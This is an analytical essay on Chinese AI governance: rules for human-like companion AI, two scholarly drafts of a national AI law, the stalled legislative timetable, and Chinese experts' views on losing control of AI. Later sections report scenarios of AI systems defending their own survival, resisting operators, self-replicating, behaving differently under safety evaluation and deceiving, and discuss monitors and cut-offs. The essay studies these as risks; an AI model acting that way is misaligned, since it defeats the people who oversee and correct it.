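Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (*Regulation and Compliance in Human-Like AI Interaction*) that Chinese regulators have moved beyond content to AI's effects on people's minds, behaviour and relationships. The rules partly support this. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 8 lists six specific prohibitions. The first four still concern content, beginning with subversion and threats to national security. The last two prohibit conduct that a keyword filter could miss: flattering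 users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and manipulating them into unreasonable decisions.

Providers also may not make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. This reaches the design of the product, which an output test can't easily do. The remaining duties follow a user through the service:

- The provider must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use.
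- If a user clearly shows an intention of self-harm or suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.
- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives at all, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.

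The right to leave gives "controllable" a fairly concrete meaning, which is that users can end their own conversations. The model keeps running, however. The provider still controls the whole service and must restrict its functions or suspend it on discovering a major safety risk.

A provider must assess its service before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial CAC offices do a desk review of the assessment reports every year and can inspect a company that failed to do an assessment. Fines under the rules themselves cannot exceed 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), even when someone has been harmed, so an order to close a service is a more serious threat to a large company.

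Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (*Precise Regulation of Human-Like AI Interaction Services*, 2026) criticises the rules for using vague concepts, not making clear which companies are responsible, and identifying vulnerable people too crudely. It argues that mental condition should count as well. This last objection is a good one, because a severely depressed forty-year-old may be more at risk from a virtual partner than a healthy seventy-year-old, but only the older person belongs to a group with special protection. The duty to respond to a crisis covers both, though the response may come late for someone who has been growing dependent for months.

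The agencies also removed a phrase about control. In Article 3 of its December 2025 public draft, the CAC called for supervision to "prevent abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). The final Article 3 instead contains wording about encouraging these services to develop in a positive direction. The agencies may have thought the phrase too vague for a rule about companions. Chinese officials and experts have written about loss of control at much greater length in non-binding texts.

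## What would scholars put in a national AI law, and why is there none yet?

Chinese scholars have published at least two complete texts for a comprehensive AI law (a single national statute on AI), neither of which has legal force. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released the Model AI Law in August 2023, and DigiChina published it in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed a second text, the Scholars' Draft, in March 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). Its seven authors include Zhang Linghan and an engineer from a think tank under the industry ministry.

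Some drafts like these feed directly into an official bill, while others come to nothing. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) cites China's privacy law as a warning. A government office asked a CASS team for help with that law, and the team produced a draft in 2005, but the project stalled for years. Little of the draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

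Zhou's team produced version 2.0 of its text in April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2025. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation, so officials probably know the text well.

### The two drafts article by article

The table compares the first version of the Model Law with the Scholars' Draft and gives article numbers in brackets. A foundation model is a large, general model that other companies can build products on.

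| Subject | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Permit for anything on a "negative list"; filing for the rest (23, 24, 44) | Licence only where another law or State Council regulation requires one (49) |
| Foundation models | All developers manage risks, set up a mostly external supervisory body and publish a yearly report (43) | Large models are "critical AI", with a yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan (50–57) |
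| General-purpose AI | No separate article | Value alignment and regular safety assessments (77) |
| Human oversight | Humans can step in or take over listed systems at any time (50) | Human supervision mechanisms for all AI; a right to reject fully automated decisions (9, 35) |
| Liability | A company that breaches its duties pays for the damage unless it proves it was not at fault (66) | Providers of critical AI must prove they were not at fault; other providers pay if they breached their duties (85) |
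| Research | Covered, and research on listed systems needs a permit (2, 24) | Outside the law (95) |
| Open source | Covered, with state encouragement (16) | Free and open-source AI is outside the law (95) |
| Regulator | A new National AI Office (12) | Existing departments under a coordination mechanism (58, 59) |
| Maximum fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue (61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (82) |

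The negative list is central to the Model Law, and all the later versions keep it. China already uses such lists for foreign investment, where a sector is open unless the list restricts it. To get an AI permit, a company must be established in China and have a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialists in human supervision and "safe and controllable" technical measures. The regulator has ten working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for the full review, which it can extend by ten. The company has to apply again if technical improvements later change the risk.

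The drafters did not say what would be on the list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation that arranged the translation, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the balance between safety and innovation would depend on its contents. Under Article 23, the regulator would consider how important AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if it were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized". The wording closely follows China's Data Security Law, which grades data in this way. That makes sense for data, which is harmless until somebody steals or alters it. But an AI agent could do serious harm without anyone attacking it, which Article 23 doesn't mention.

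The Scholars' Draft applies its strictest duties to "critical AI" and has no such list. Critical AI covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use. The test for foundation models is closer to measuring capability than the 2022 algorithm rules, which are based mainly on a service's social reach. But Zhang and colleagues gave no numbers for the required level. If a model has to be large on all three measures, a very capable one with few users would not meet this test.

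A company with critical AI would have to set up a safety unit, name a responsible person and assess the risks every year. Regulators would carry out random tests and organise emergency drills. Article 56 is oddly weak on stopping a system. After an incident the company must take "appropriate remedial measures", but it only "may" interrupt operation and "shall" resume promptly once the risk is gone. The drafters may have been thinking of power grids and hospitals, where switching off the AI could itself be dangerous. The rule is much less suitable for a model that is resisting its operators.

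### Control of the most capable systems

The Model Law goes further on human control. Article 4 requires that humans can continuously supervise and control AI, and Article 50 specifically requires providers of listed systems to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time during automated operation. Article 42, which lists developers' duties separately, does not include this requirement. The permit conditions partly make up for the omission because they also apply to research and development.

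Zhang and colleagues were more explicit about advanced AI. Under Article 77 of their draft, developers of "general AI" must use value alignment (training a system so that its aims match human values) and other technical means to make it safe and trustworthy. They must also regularly assess its safety in light of its capabilities and report the results to the regulator. The draft defines general AI as having "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in several fields, which arguably already described the chatbots of 2024. But Article 77 sets no standard for models to meet and doesn't specify what the regulator should do if the results are bad.

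The exemptions would matter a great deal if a company trained a very capable model, used it internally for three months to write software, and then put it online for anyone to download free.

Under the Model Law, a company would need a permit before it began developing a model on the negative list. For a model not on the list, the company would have to file only after launch, within ten working days. Its duties as a foundation-model developer would apply earlier, including setting up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.

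Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could argue that the training and internal use were "scientific research activities", which Article 95 exempts from the law. The drafters regulate development but did not explain how it differs from research. Once the model was free online, the company could also claim the exemption for free and open-source AI, and then neither Article 77 nor the rules on critical AI would apply. This would be a large gap, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have released very capable models this way. Zhang and colleagues may not have meant the exemption to be so broad, because Article 90 separately protects open-source foundation models from shared liability. That protection would be almost pointless if the law did not apply to them.

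In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), an interview published by Fudan University, the university's Yao Xu points out that anyone can download an open-source model and use it at will, so it is hard to connect later harm to the developer. This is a good reason to limit the developer's liability after release, but not to skip safety tests before release, when the developer still has full control of the model.

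Later versions of the Model Law are also friendlier to developers. According to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025), version 3.0 would clarify when developers may train open-source foundation models on copyrighted material, and better protect generative AI providers from infringement claims. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, also list open-source incentives, tax breaks for small companies and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection is the most useful addition for frontier risk, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a laboratory has ignored a dangerous test result.

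### No rights for the machine

Neither draft treats AI as a legal subject. In the Model Law, AI is an "automated system", and the duties fall on the individuals and organisations that develop, provide or use it. Under Article 36 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues, AI output can qualify for copyright or a patent depending on how much the user contributed, but the owner must be a human, a company or another legal entity. If the provider and the user have not agreed on ownership, the user gets the rights. The courts had reached much the same position without a new law.

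Both drafts also make people and companies pay for damage. The Scholars' Draft encourages AI companies to take out insurance and lets an injured person claim from the insurer, and the wrongdoer pays any shortfall. Unlike Shi Guanbin's insurance scheme, this does not require the robot to be a legal person.

Personhood still comes up occasionally in the discussion of legislation. Sun Xiaoxia, the Zhejiang University law professor who wrote the essay on "risk anxiety" in *Twenty-First Century*, can imagine a limited legal personality for highly autonomous AI, but only as a way to assign responsibility and distribute risk.

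The drafters disagree more about who should regulate AI than about what AI is. A National AI Office could gather technical experts in one place and deal with a model that people use in every industry. But it would take over work that the CAC and several ministries now do, and those bodies might well resist. Zhang and colleagues leave each department in charge of its own field. Their approach would be easier to adopt, but it makes it more likely that nobody is responsible for a general-purpose model.

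### From an "AI law" to "healthy development"

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a draft AI law. It mentioned the bill again in its 2024 legislative plan, but dropped it from the 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

On 9 March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, said in its annual report that the committee would step up research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research*. Two months later the Standing Committee and the State Council released their plans for the year on the same day.

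The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, none of them an AI law. AI appears only in the lowest tier, for projects still in preparation. The committee names some planned statutes in that tier, such as a telecommunications law, but lists AI's "healthy development" only as a topic for legislation, alongside online violence and support for agriculture. It asks the responsible bodies to research and draft quickly, and will schedule reviews as circumstances allow.

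The State Council sounded keener. In the preface to its 2026 legislative plan, it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", according to the English version in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But an AI law is not among the 14 bills it planned to submit or the 28 others it was preparing. "Comprehensive legislation" is also vaguer than "AI law", so the State Council could fulfil the promise with something other than a single statute.

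No bill has appeared since then. Neither Xinhua's *China's top legislature convenes standing committee session* (2026), on the June session, nor its *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), on the August session, mentions an AI law among the bills. At the latest session, which ended on 6 November, lawmakers adopted no national AI law, though they ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. If the Standing Committee received a bill at the end of 2026 and took the usual six to fourteen months, it would pass the law between mid-2027 and early 2028.

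The August session did deal with autonomous vehicles, which have a chapter in the revised Road Traffic Safety Law that the State Council submitted. According to the *People's Daily* (2026), a self-driving car would have to pass a test on following traffic rules and be registered before it could use public roads. If it then broke those rules, the manufacturer or importer would have to answer for the offence. Manufacturers could not exaggerate their cars' self-driving functions, and delivery platforms could not use algorithms to push their workers into breaking traffic rules. If the legislature passes the revision, traffic law will have settled one of the favourite examples in the personhood debate.

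### Legislate now or later?

Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, called in the *Legal Daily* on 24 December 2025 for progress on AI legislation. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) describes the newspaper as the Party's official legal journal, so AI legislation was evidently still open for discussion.

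Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) make a more detailed case in *人工智能立法* (*AI Legislation*), which compares China with the European Union. They criticize unclear aims, uncertainty about who regulates AI, and rigid methods. They want a law that sets out general principles followed by specific rules, including a clear safety minimum. The minimum is partly meant to protect companies, because they worry that officials will otherwise treat too many questions about AI as security problems and harm innovation.

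Mei Xiaying (2025), a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (*The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law*) that the time for a unified law is not fully ripe. Mei gives three reasons:

- Legislators have not finished changing how they think about AI.
- Law can respond to technology only slowly and to a limited extent.
- A unified law needs to offer something new and systematic, and the theory for this is not ready.

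Mei thinks the theory should rest on deep-learning algorithms and on the relationship between humans and machines. But Mei argues that ideas such as transparency and explainability will not be coherent until researchers can see inside the "black box" of a model. This standard seems too demanding, since regulators approve medicines when trials show they are safe and effective, even if nobody fully understands how they work. A legislature could similarly require tests of what a model does.

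A law might also go out of date very quickly, a worry Chen Jidong (2026) raises in the title of an article, *制定即消亡?* (*Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*). Yao sees a similar problem in Europe, where officials already find the AI Act hard to implement and will find it extremely difficult to change. Yao considers an all-encompassing law "by no means the best path" for China and prefers "moving fast in small steps" with the existing rules. Companies have filed nearly 800 models under one set of these rules, the 2023 rules on generative AI, and Yao thinks it is worth discussing whether the filing procedure needs reform.

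In July 2026 two other scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University, argued in a *Legal Daily* interview for starting with rules for particular sectors and passing a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place". The interview appears in English as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Court cases, local legislation and pilot programmes would show what works. They don't say how anyone would know that the conditions had been met, so their proposal sets no timetable for a national law.

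The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Zhi and Dai accept that a comprehensive law should eventually come, and both groups of drafters tried to write laws that can change. The regulator would update the Model Law's negative list from time to time, and regulators would adjust the grading standards in the Scholars' Draft as technology develops. The objection that a law would soon be outdated is therefore weaker against these drafts than against a statute full of fixed technical definitions. The drawback is that companies wouldn't know from the statute alone which of their systems need a permit or count as critical.

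The main question is whether a framework law with few details would be worth having before regulators know what rules to add to it. It could at least settle who is in charge and give regulators powers they now lack. But it could also create a poor division of responsibilities that would be hard to undo.

Officials have so far been closer to Zhi and Dai's view. In early 2026, Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, published an article based on a 2024 speech. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) presents the article as a sign of both new priorities and continuity with earlier policy. One official's article does not commit the legislature, but a tailored approach fits the traffic bill better than a single law for all AI.

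Sun Xiaoxia focuses more on how a law should classify AI than on when it should be passed. Sun separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands and judges (智), and considers both in relation to the task (事). On this view, a typical danger today is a system that acts quickly and fluently but judges badly. Such a system may be acceptable in a game but not in a hospital. Sun argues that a law that starts from a list of risks would not account for this, and that the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems mainly by where people use them, does not either.

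Sun also accuses the public of a "conjunction fallacy" because people imagine that bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence will all arrive together, although several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them alone. Sun is right about the probability, but this isn't a good argument against lists. People can prepare for several risks without expecting them to occur together, as homeowners do when they insure against both fire and flood. Sun's own scheme would help with frontier risk in one respect, by making a system's capabilities part of its basic legal classification. But Sun then assigns rules by field, such as medicine, finance or media, and a general-purpose model belongs to all of them.

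### How much of the dispute is about frontier risk?

Very little of the dispute over timing is about frontier risk. Zhi and Dai want legislators to focus on data circulation, intellectual property and legal liability. They mention security assessments and "safety red lines", but not loss of control. Yao told an interviewer that the most worrying issue in AI governance was the growing gap between rich and poor countries. The State Council's 2026 list of subjects for AI legislation includes data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains. Mei comes closer to frontier risk by insisting that humans must remain in charge and that the law should deal with alignment, but Mei's reasons for delay are about legal theory.

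The drafts themselves include more on frontier risk, though still not much. The Scholars' Draft devotes 18 of its 96 articles to promoting AI, through computing power, data, talent and tax credits, and one to the special duties of general AI developers. Its rules on critical AI add some protection. The Model Law's permits, external supervision of foundation models and provisions for humans to take over from AI systems would do more, if the regulator put the right systems on the list. Zhou of Concordia AI saw these provisions in 2023 as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on frontier risks. They do show that some influential scholars took the danger seriously early on, but the later debate over whether to pass a law has mostly been about other issues.

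The absence of a law is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials reject controls on frontier AI, but it does limit what they can do. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through a departmental rule. The CAC can make a company file its chatbot, but a general requirement to get a permit before training a dangerous model would need a statute or action by the State Council. Starting with sector rules is sensible for data and copyright, where legislators can correct their mistakes. For the most capable models, it leaves regulators without permits, the strongest tool in the Model Law, while companies continue to build them.

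## Who in China warns of losing control of AI, and who disagrees?

The best-known Chinese warnings about losing control of AI have come from computer scientists, and the issue has had only a small place in the dispute over China's AI law. On 18 July 2023, a few weeks before the first Model AI Law came out, one of these scientists, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He was one of two outside experts invited to the meeting (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023).

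### What the scientists fear

Zeng worried that AI would exploit people. According to the UN's meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, he called current systems information-processing tools that seem intelligent but have no real understanding, so nobody should trust them to help humans make decisions. He saw a risk of extinction from both near-term and long-term AI, because humans have no protection yet against AI's "utilization of human weakness". A system could exploit those weaknesses without being conscious or wishing anyone harm. For this to cause extinction, people would also have to give the system control over something very dangerous, or be tricked into using it themselves.

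Zeng has also described a more familiar danger, that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). He asked why it should be kind to us if we are unkind to other forms of life, and concluded that the main obstacle to coexistence lies in humans. This conclusion would be hopeful if a superintelligence copied our treatment of animals, but it might take no interest in how we behave. In *AI for the good of international peace and security*, the text of his briefing, Zeng (2023) proposed a more practical remedy for governments, with the United Nations playing the central role in setting up a framework for AI.

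Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, helped to build China's internet censorship system. In 2020 he argued that if AI systems came to defend their own "right to survive", they would harm humans to protect themselves, which would be a disaster for humanity. His career makes it hard to dismiss this concern as a foreign idea held only by scientists who attend international conferences.

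The bluntest warning came from Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao thought the destruction could come either from the nature of the computer or from malicious people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech at length.

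Yao's remedies are more specific. He is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Their 2023 statement called for red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. They would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

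The mention of copies matters because switching off one machine achieves little if the model is already running on another. Chinese researchers have begun to study this problem in existing models. *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, lists Chinese papers on self-replicating AI systems (December 2024), models that behave differently under safety evaluation (May 2025) and deception (October 2025).

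### When "loss of control" means something smaller

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has spoken of losing control of AI in a much more ordinary sense. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once robots approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" of very rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain or steer. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, at that time he dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons and was more concerned about deepfake fraud.

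Zhang wants a "third generation" of AI that combines human knowledge with learning from data, and he wants the whole process supervised, from research to use. But he thinks intelligence and control are in tension, because a machine can become intelligent only if people give it "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". If he is right, no AI can be both highly capable and completely obedient, so "controllable" in a law has to mean something weaker than complete obedience. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

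Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was optimistic in 2015. He hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil. By 2021 he and six co-authors were writing about defences against artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things humans can). They saw danger in models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". They proposed understanding the systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers build and train them.

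The third danger is the closest to Fang's, but the paper is inconsistent about it. It treats consciousness as what would let a machine escape human control, but also recommends developing humanlike consciousness so that the machine can learn to learn.

Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months. In 2025 he said that the better response was to speed up defences, and that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. The comparison works well for hacking, where attackers and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws. It is less convincing for a model that resists its own developers, because the danger then comes from a system they are building themselves.

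Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, focuses less on how a catastrophe would happen than on how little safety research there is compared with work on capabilities. In a speech at the 2024 World AI Conference, he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should rise together, like a line at that angle on a graph. A related paper sorts safety methods into three layers. The first trains a model to be roughly aligned, the second lets people intervene in it, and the third has the model reflect on its own values and the consequences of its actions.

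The law is easy to remember but hard to apply, since there is no common unit for measuring safety and capability. A model twice as capable may also need far more than twice as much protection. Even so, Zhou's laboratory produces some of China's best research on dangerous capabilities. He presents its SafeWork-R1 model as an example of AI that is safe by design, but this example is less convincing because the training method does not obviously differ from the usual one.

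### An AI "Chernobyl"

Among policy scholars, Xue Lan has aligned himself most closely with the scientists. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". That warning is hard to reconcile with his theory of agile governance, which relies on correcting mistakes.

Legal scholars have mostly worried about dangers other than losing control of AI. Liu Yanhong, who in 2019 had mocked colleagues for writing law for imaginary machines, published an article in *Oriental Law* in 2023 on the safety risks of generative AI. She feared that foreign systems such as ChatGPT would handle Chinese data on a huge scale and bring ideological infiltration and "digital hegemony". Her concern was anquan in the sense of national security. Mei Xiaying, who wants AI law to deal with alignment, is a partial exception.

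In June 2025, the policy journal *China Soft Science* (中国软科学) published a much more direct treatment, *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025), on how to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Weng Chunlu was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and had support from a major state grant for research on national security law.

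Weng argues that ordinary risk management considers only how a danger develops and what damage it does. He adds an earlier stage, which examines what kind of system is causing the danger, and a final stage, which deals with effects on future generations. He thinks AI needs this treatment because humans and machines cannot fully follow each other's reasoning and because an automated system can act before anyone has time to correct a small error.

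The first is a safety threshold, which he defines as the critical point in a particular system's development before its risks exceed humans' ability to control them. Weng thinks the threshold should move, because a fixed one would be too strict in some conditions and useless in others. The system would adjust the threshold using information it collects about its internal state, its surroundings and past accidents. Outsiders could examine the reasons for each change, and users would see the safety level in real time.

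Worst-case planning comes next. Designers should treat a system's escape from human control as certain to happen, instead of as an unlikely event, and prepare for it in several ways:

- Monitors would examine the system's underlying decisions as well as its output.
- A physical cut-off, independent of the software, would work like a circuit breaker.
- Models that can write code on their own would go into a high-danger class and undergo a "cognitive audit" every month.
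- Robots able to act in the physical world would require a deposit in proportion to the most damage they could do.
- If any region detected an extreme risk, it could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems all over the world until experts had assessed them.
- Developers would be responsible for their systems' extreme behaviour for life.

The last part is redundancy, which for Weng means different kinds of protection rather than several copies of the same one. A city that uses AI to run its services would have a simple offline version to keep water and electricity running. Developers would have to offer at least three technically different safeguards for the same risk, and an independent tester would help choose the best combination.

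Redundancy is the most practical part of the plan, because engineers already use it in aircraft and power stations and it works even if nobody knows what will go wrong. The threshold is the weakest part, because Weng gives no number or test for it, and a movable threshold is dangerous if a company under pressure to release a model can help to move it. The high-danger class is clear, but it would cover most of the industry because so many models can write code. A worldwide freeze would need an authority that no country has accepted, and would be very hard to enforce against models people have already downloaded.

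Cut-offs can also backfire. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power.

Weng ends with an idea from the Chinese science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*. He suggests that in critical fields some people should live entirely apart from AI, so that no system can learn how they think and humanity keeps a last "weapon" against it. He admits this sounds like science fiction, but it follows from his assumption that control will fail.

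### A contract with a superintelligence

Another long treatment came from Fudan University at the 2026 World AI Conference. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual approach to AI risk, which is to identify dangers, measure them and then manage them, will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They think this approach depends on three mistaken assumptions: that AI develops continuously, that it can be sorted into levels, and that it is a tool.

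Yang and colleagues instead propose "spherical risk", a concept they take from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Sloterdijk holds that people always live inside shared spaces, from the bond between mother and child to nations and religions, and that these spaces shape who they are. Yang and colleagues think that humans and AI are creating new spaces of this kind. On their view, the danger comes from within a relationship that gradually changes what a person believes and wants, so nobody can assign it a probability as they would for an earthquake.

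The main example in the Chinese edition is a 36-year-old American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide about two months later. His father sued Google. The case shows how much harm such a relationship can do, but it does not support the larger argument, because it did not involve superintelligence. Ordinary regulation can also address this danger, as China's rules on AI companions already try to do.

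The proposed remedy is an "intelligent contract" between humans and machines, which would monitor "ethical frictions" in real time and suspend any conflict that arose. The system would record the conflict in a four-valued logic, which normally allows a statement to be true, false, both or neither. People would discuss the conflict and make the final decision. An "Ethicist AI" would draw up these contracts. Its name echoes "Scientist AI", a proposal by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

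It is unclear why a superintelligence would keep such a contract. Yang and colleagues note that states which sign a pact out of necessity may leave it once they become strong, but they hope that a contract based on a shared pursuit of a good life would last longer. A superintelligence, however, would be the strongest party, and if it accepted every suspension and human decision, the problem of control would already have been solved.

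The report is also less alarming than its subject suggests. The Chinese edition sorts ethical questions by whether they hinder innovation, fit in with it or promote it, and its ultimate goal is to make China a leading power in science and technology. It puts value alignment in the middle group, and says the problems in that group can be handled by engineers and would not cause a social crisis. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that superintelligence threatens the structure of human existence. Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University and one of the report's advisers, asked how to divide liability when several AI systems cause harm together, a question closer to ordinary legal work.

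Sun and Wang (2026), two philosophers, fear that AI will end up imposing its values on humans. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, they prefer to limit the AI itself by restricting each model's lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence. A "decay function" would slowly weaken a model until it stopped working. Limits on computing power are fairly easy to check because large data centres are hard to hide. A built-in lifespan is less useful, because a company could train a replacement, and a model able to modify itself might remove the limit.

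### The doubters

One common reason for giving loss of control a low priority is that it seems unlikely to happen soon. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based Concordia AI, describes a comprehensive safety report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank acknowledged that general AI could escape human control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

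This is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget among harms that people can repair. It works less well for permanent harm, where severity may matter more than likelihood, and for safety measures that take years to develop. Weng makes the opposite mistake by treating the worst case as certain, which gives a regulator no way to decide how much to spend on it compared with fraud or hacking.

Others, such as Yao Xu and Sun Xiaoxia, worry more about global inequality or about regulating too early. They could accept that a catastrophe is possible but think that strict rules have definite drawbacks today and only a remote, uncertain benefit.

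Dong Ting of Tsinghua is suspicious of the whole discussion. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong 2025), first published in *China Daily*, starts with the World AI Conference that July, where the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival. Officials and scientists nodded in agreement but continued to compete. Dong had long wondered why even a threat to survival could not unite people, and concluded that defining AI risk had itself become a form of competition.

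In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics, where it can use its experience of regulating data. Dong applies the same analysis to China, arguing that its description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong does not accuse foreigners of inventing the danger to restrain China, but readers who already believe they did will find support in the article.

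A claim should be checked when the people making it stand to benefit, but it may still be true. Dong partly accepts this, insisting that technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. Dong disagrees with scientists such as Yao mainly about what to do internationally. Dong considers a single global framework unachievable and unnecessary, and wants countries to try out competing systems and learn from one another. But that would not protect anyone if one country's experiment let a dangerous model escape.

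People who take catastrophic risk seriously also disagree about open models. Bengio has warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, answered him in a newspaper article in February 2025. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

The podcaster Nathan Labenz heard another defence of open models during his visit. Chinese officials and researchers seemed fairly comfortable with them because they believed the state could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet and find anyone still running it. Labenz points out that no other government could do this. His conversations were anonymous, so nobody can check how common the view is, but it would explain why people who want control over AI also favour releasing it. Removing a model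 from the Chinese internet would, however, do little to protect China from a pathogen that someone abroad had used the model to make.

### A safety institute without its own staff

Fu is the best-known public supporter of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which gave several of these experts a shared platform in February 2025. Britain and the United States had announced government institutes to test advanced AI in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted a Chinese equivalent. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace what happened next.

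At a Beijing Academy conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a national institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Rival groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. At the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Association appeared at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

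The Association is a network of existing bodies, so nobody had to win the competition. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The Center has little connection with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the Association's leading individuals. Fu is closely connected to it but does not appear on its website.

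The Association describes its purpose as "representing China" in dialogue with similar institutes abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. DigiChina found no clear sign that the Association was a formal government office, though Fu said it had government support. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. The Association does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

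Its name puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese. The English version of its founding document calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems, without thresholds. This may be loose translation, but a threshold is a much firmer commitment than a warning.

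The Association has had some effect in China. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 the Association organised the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How large is this group?

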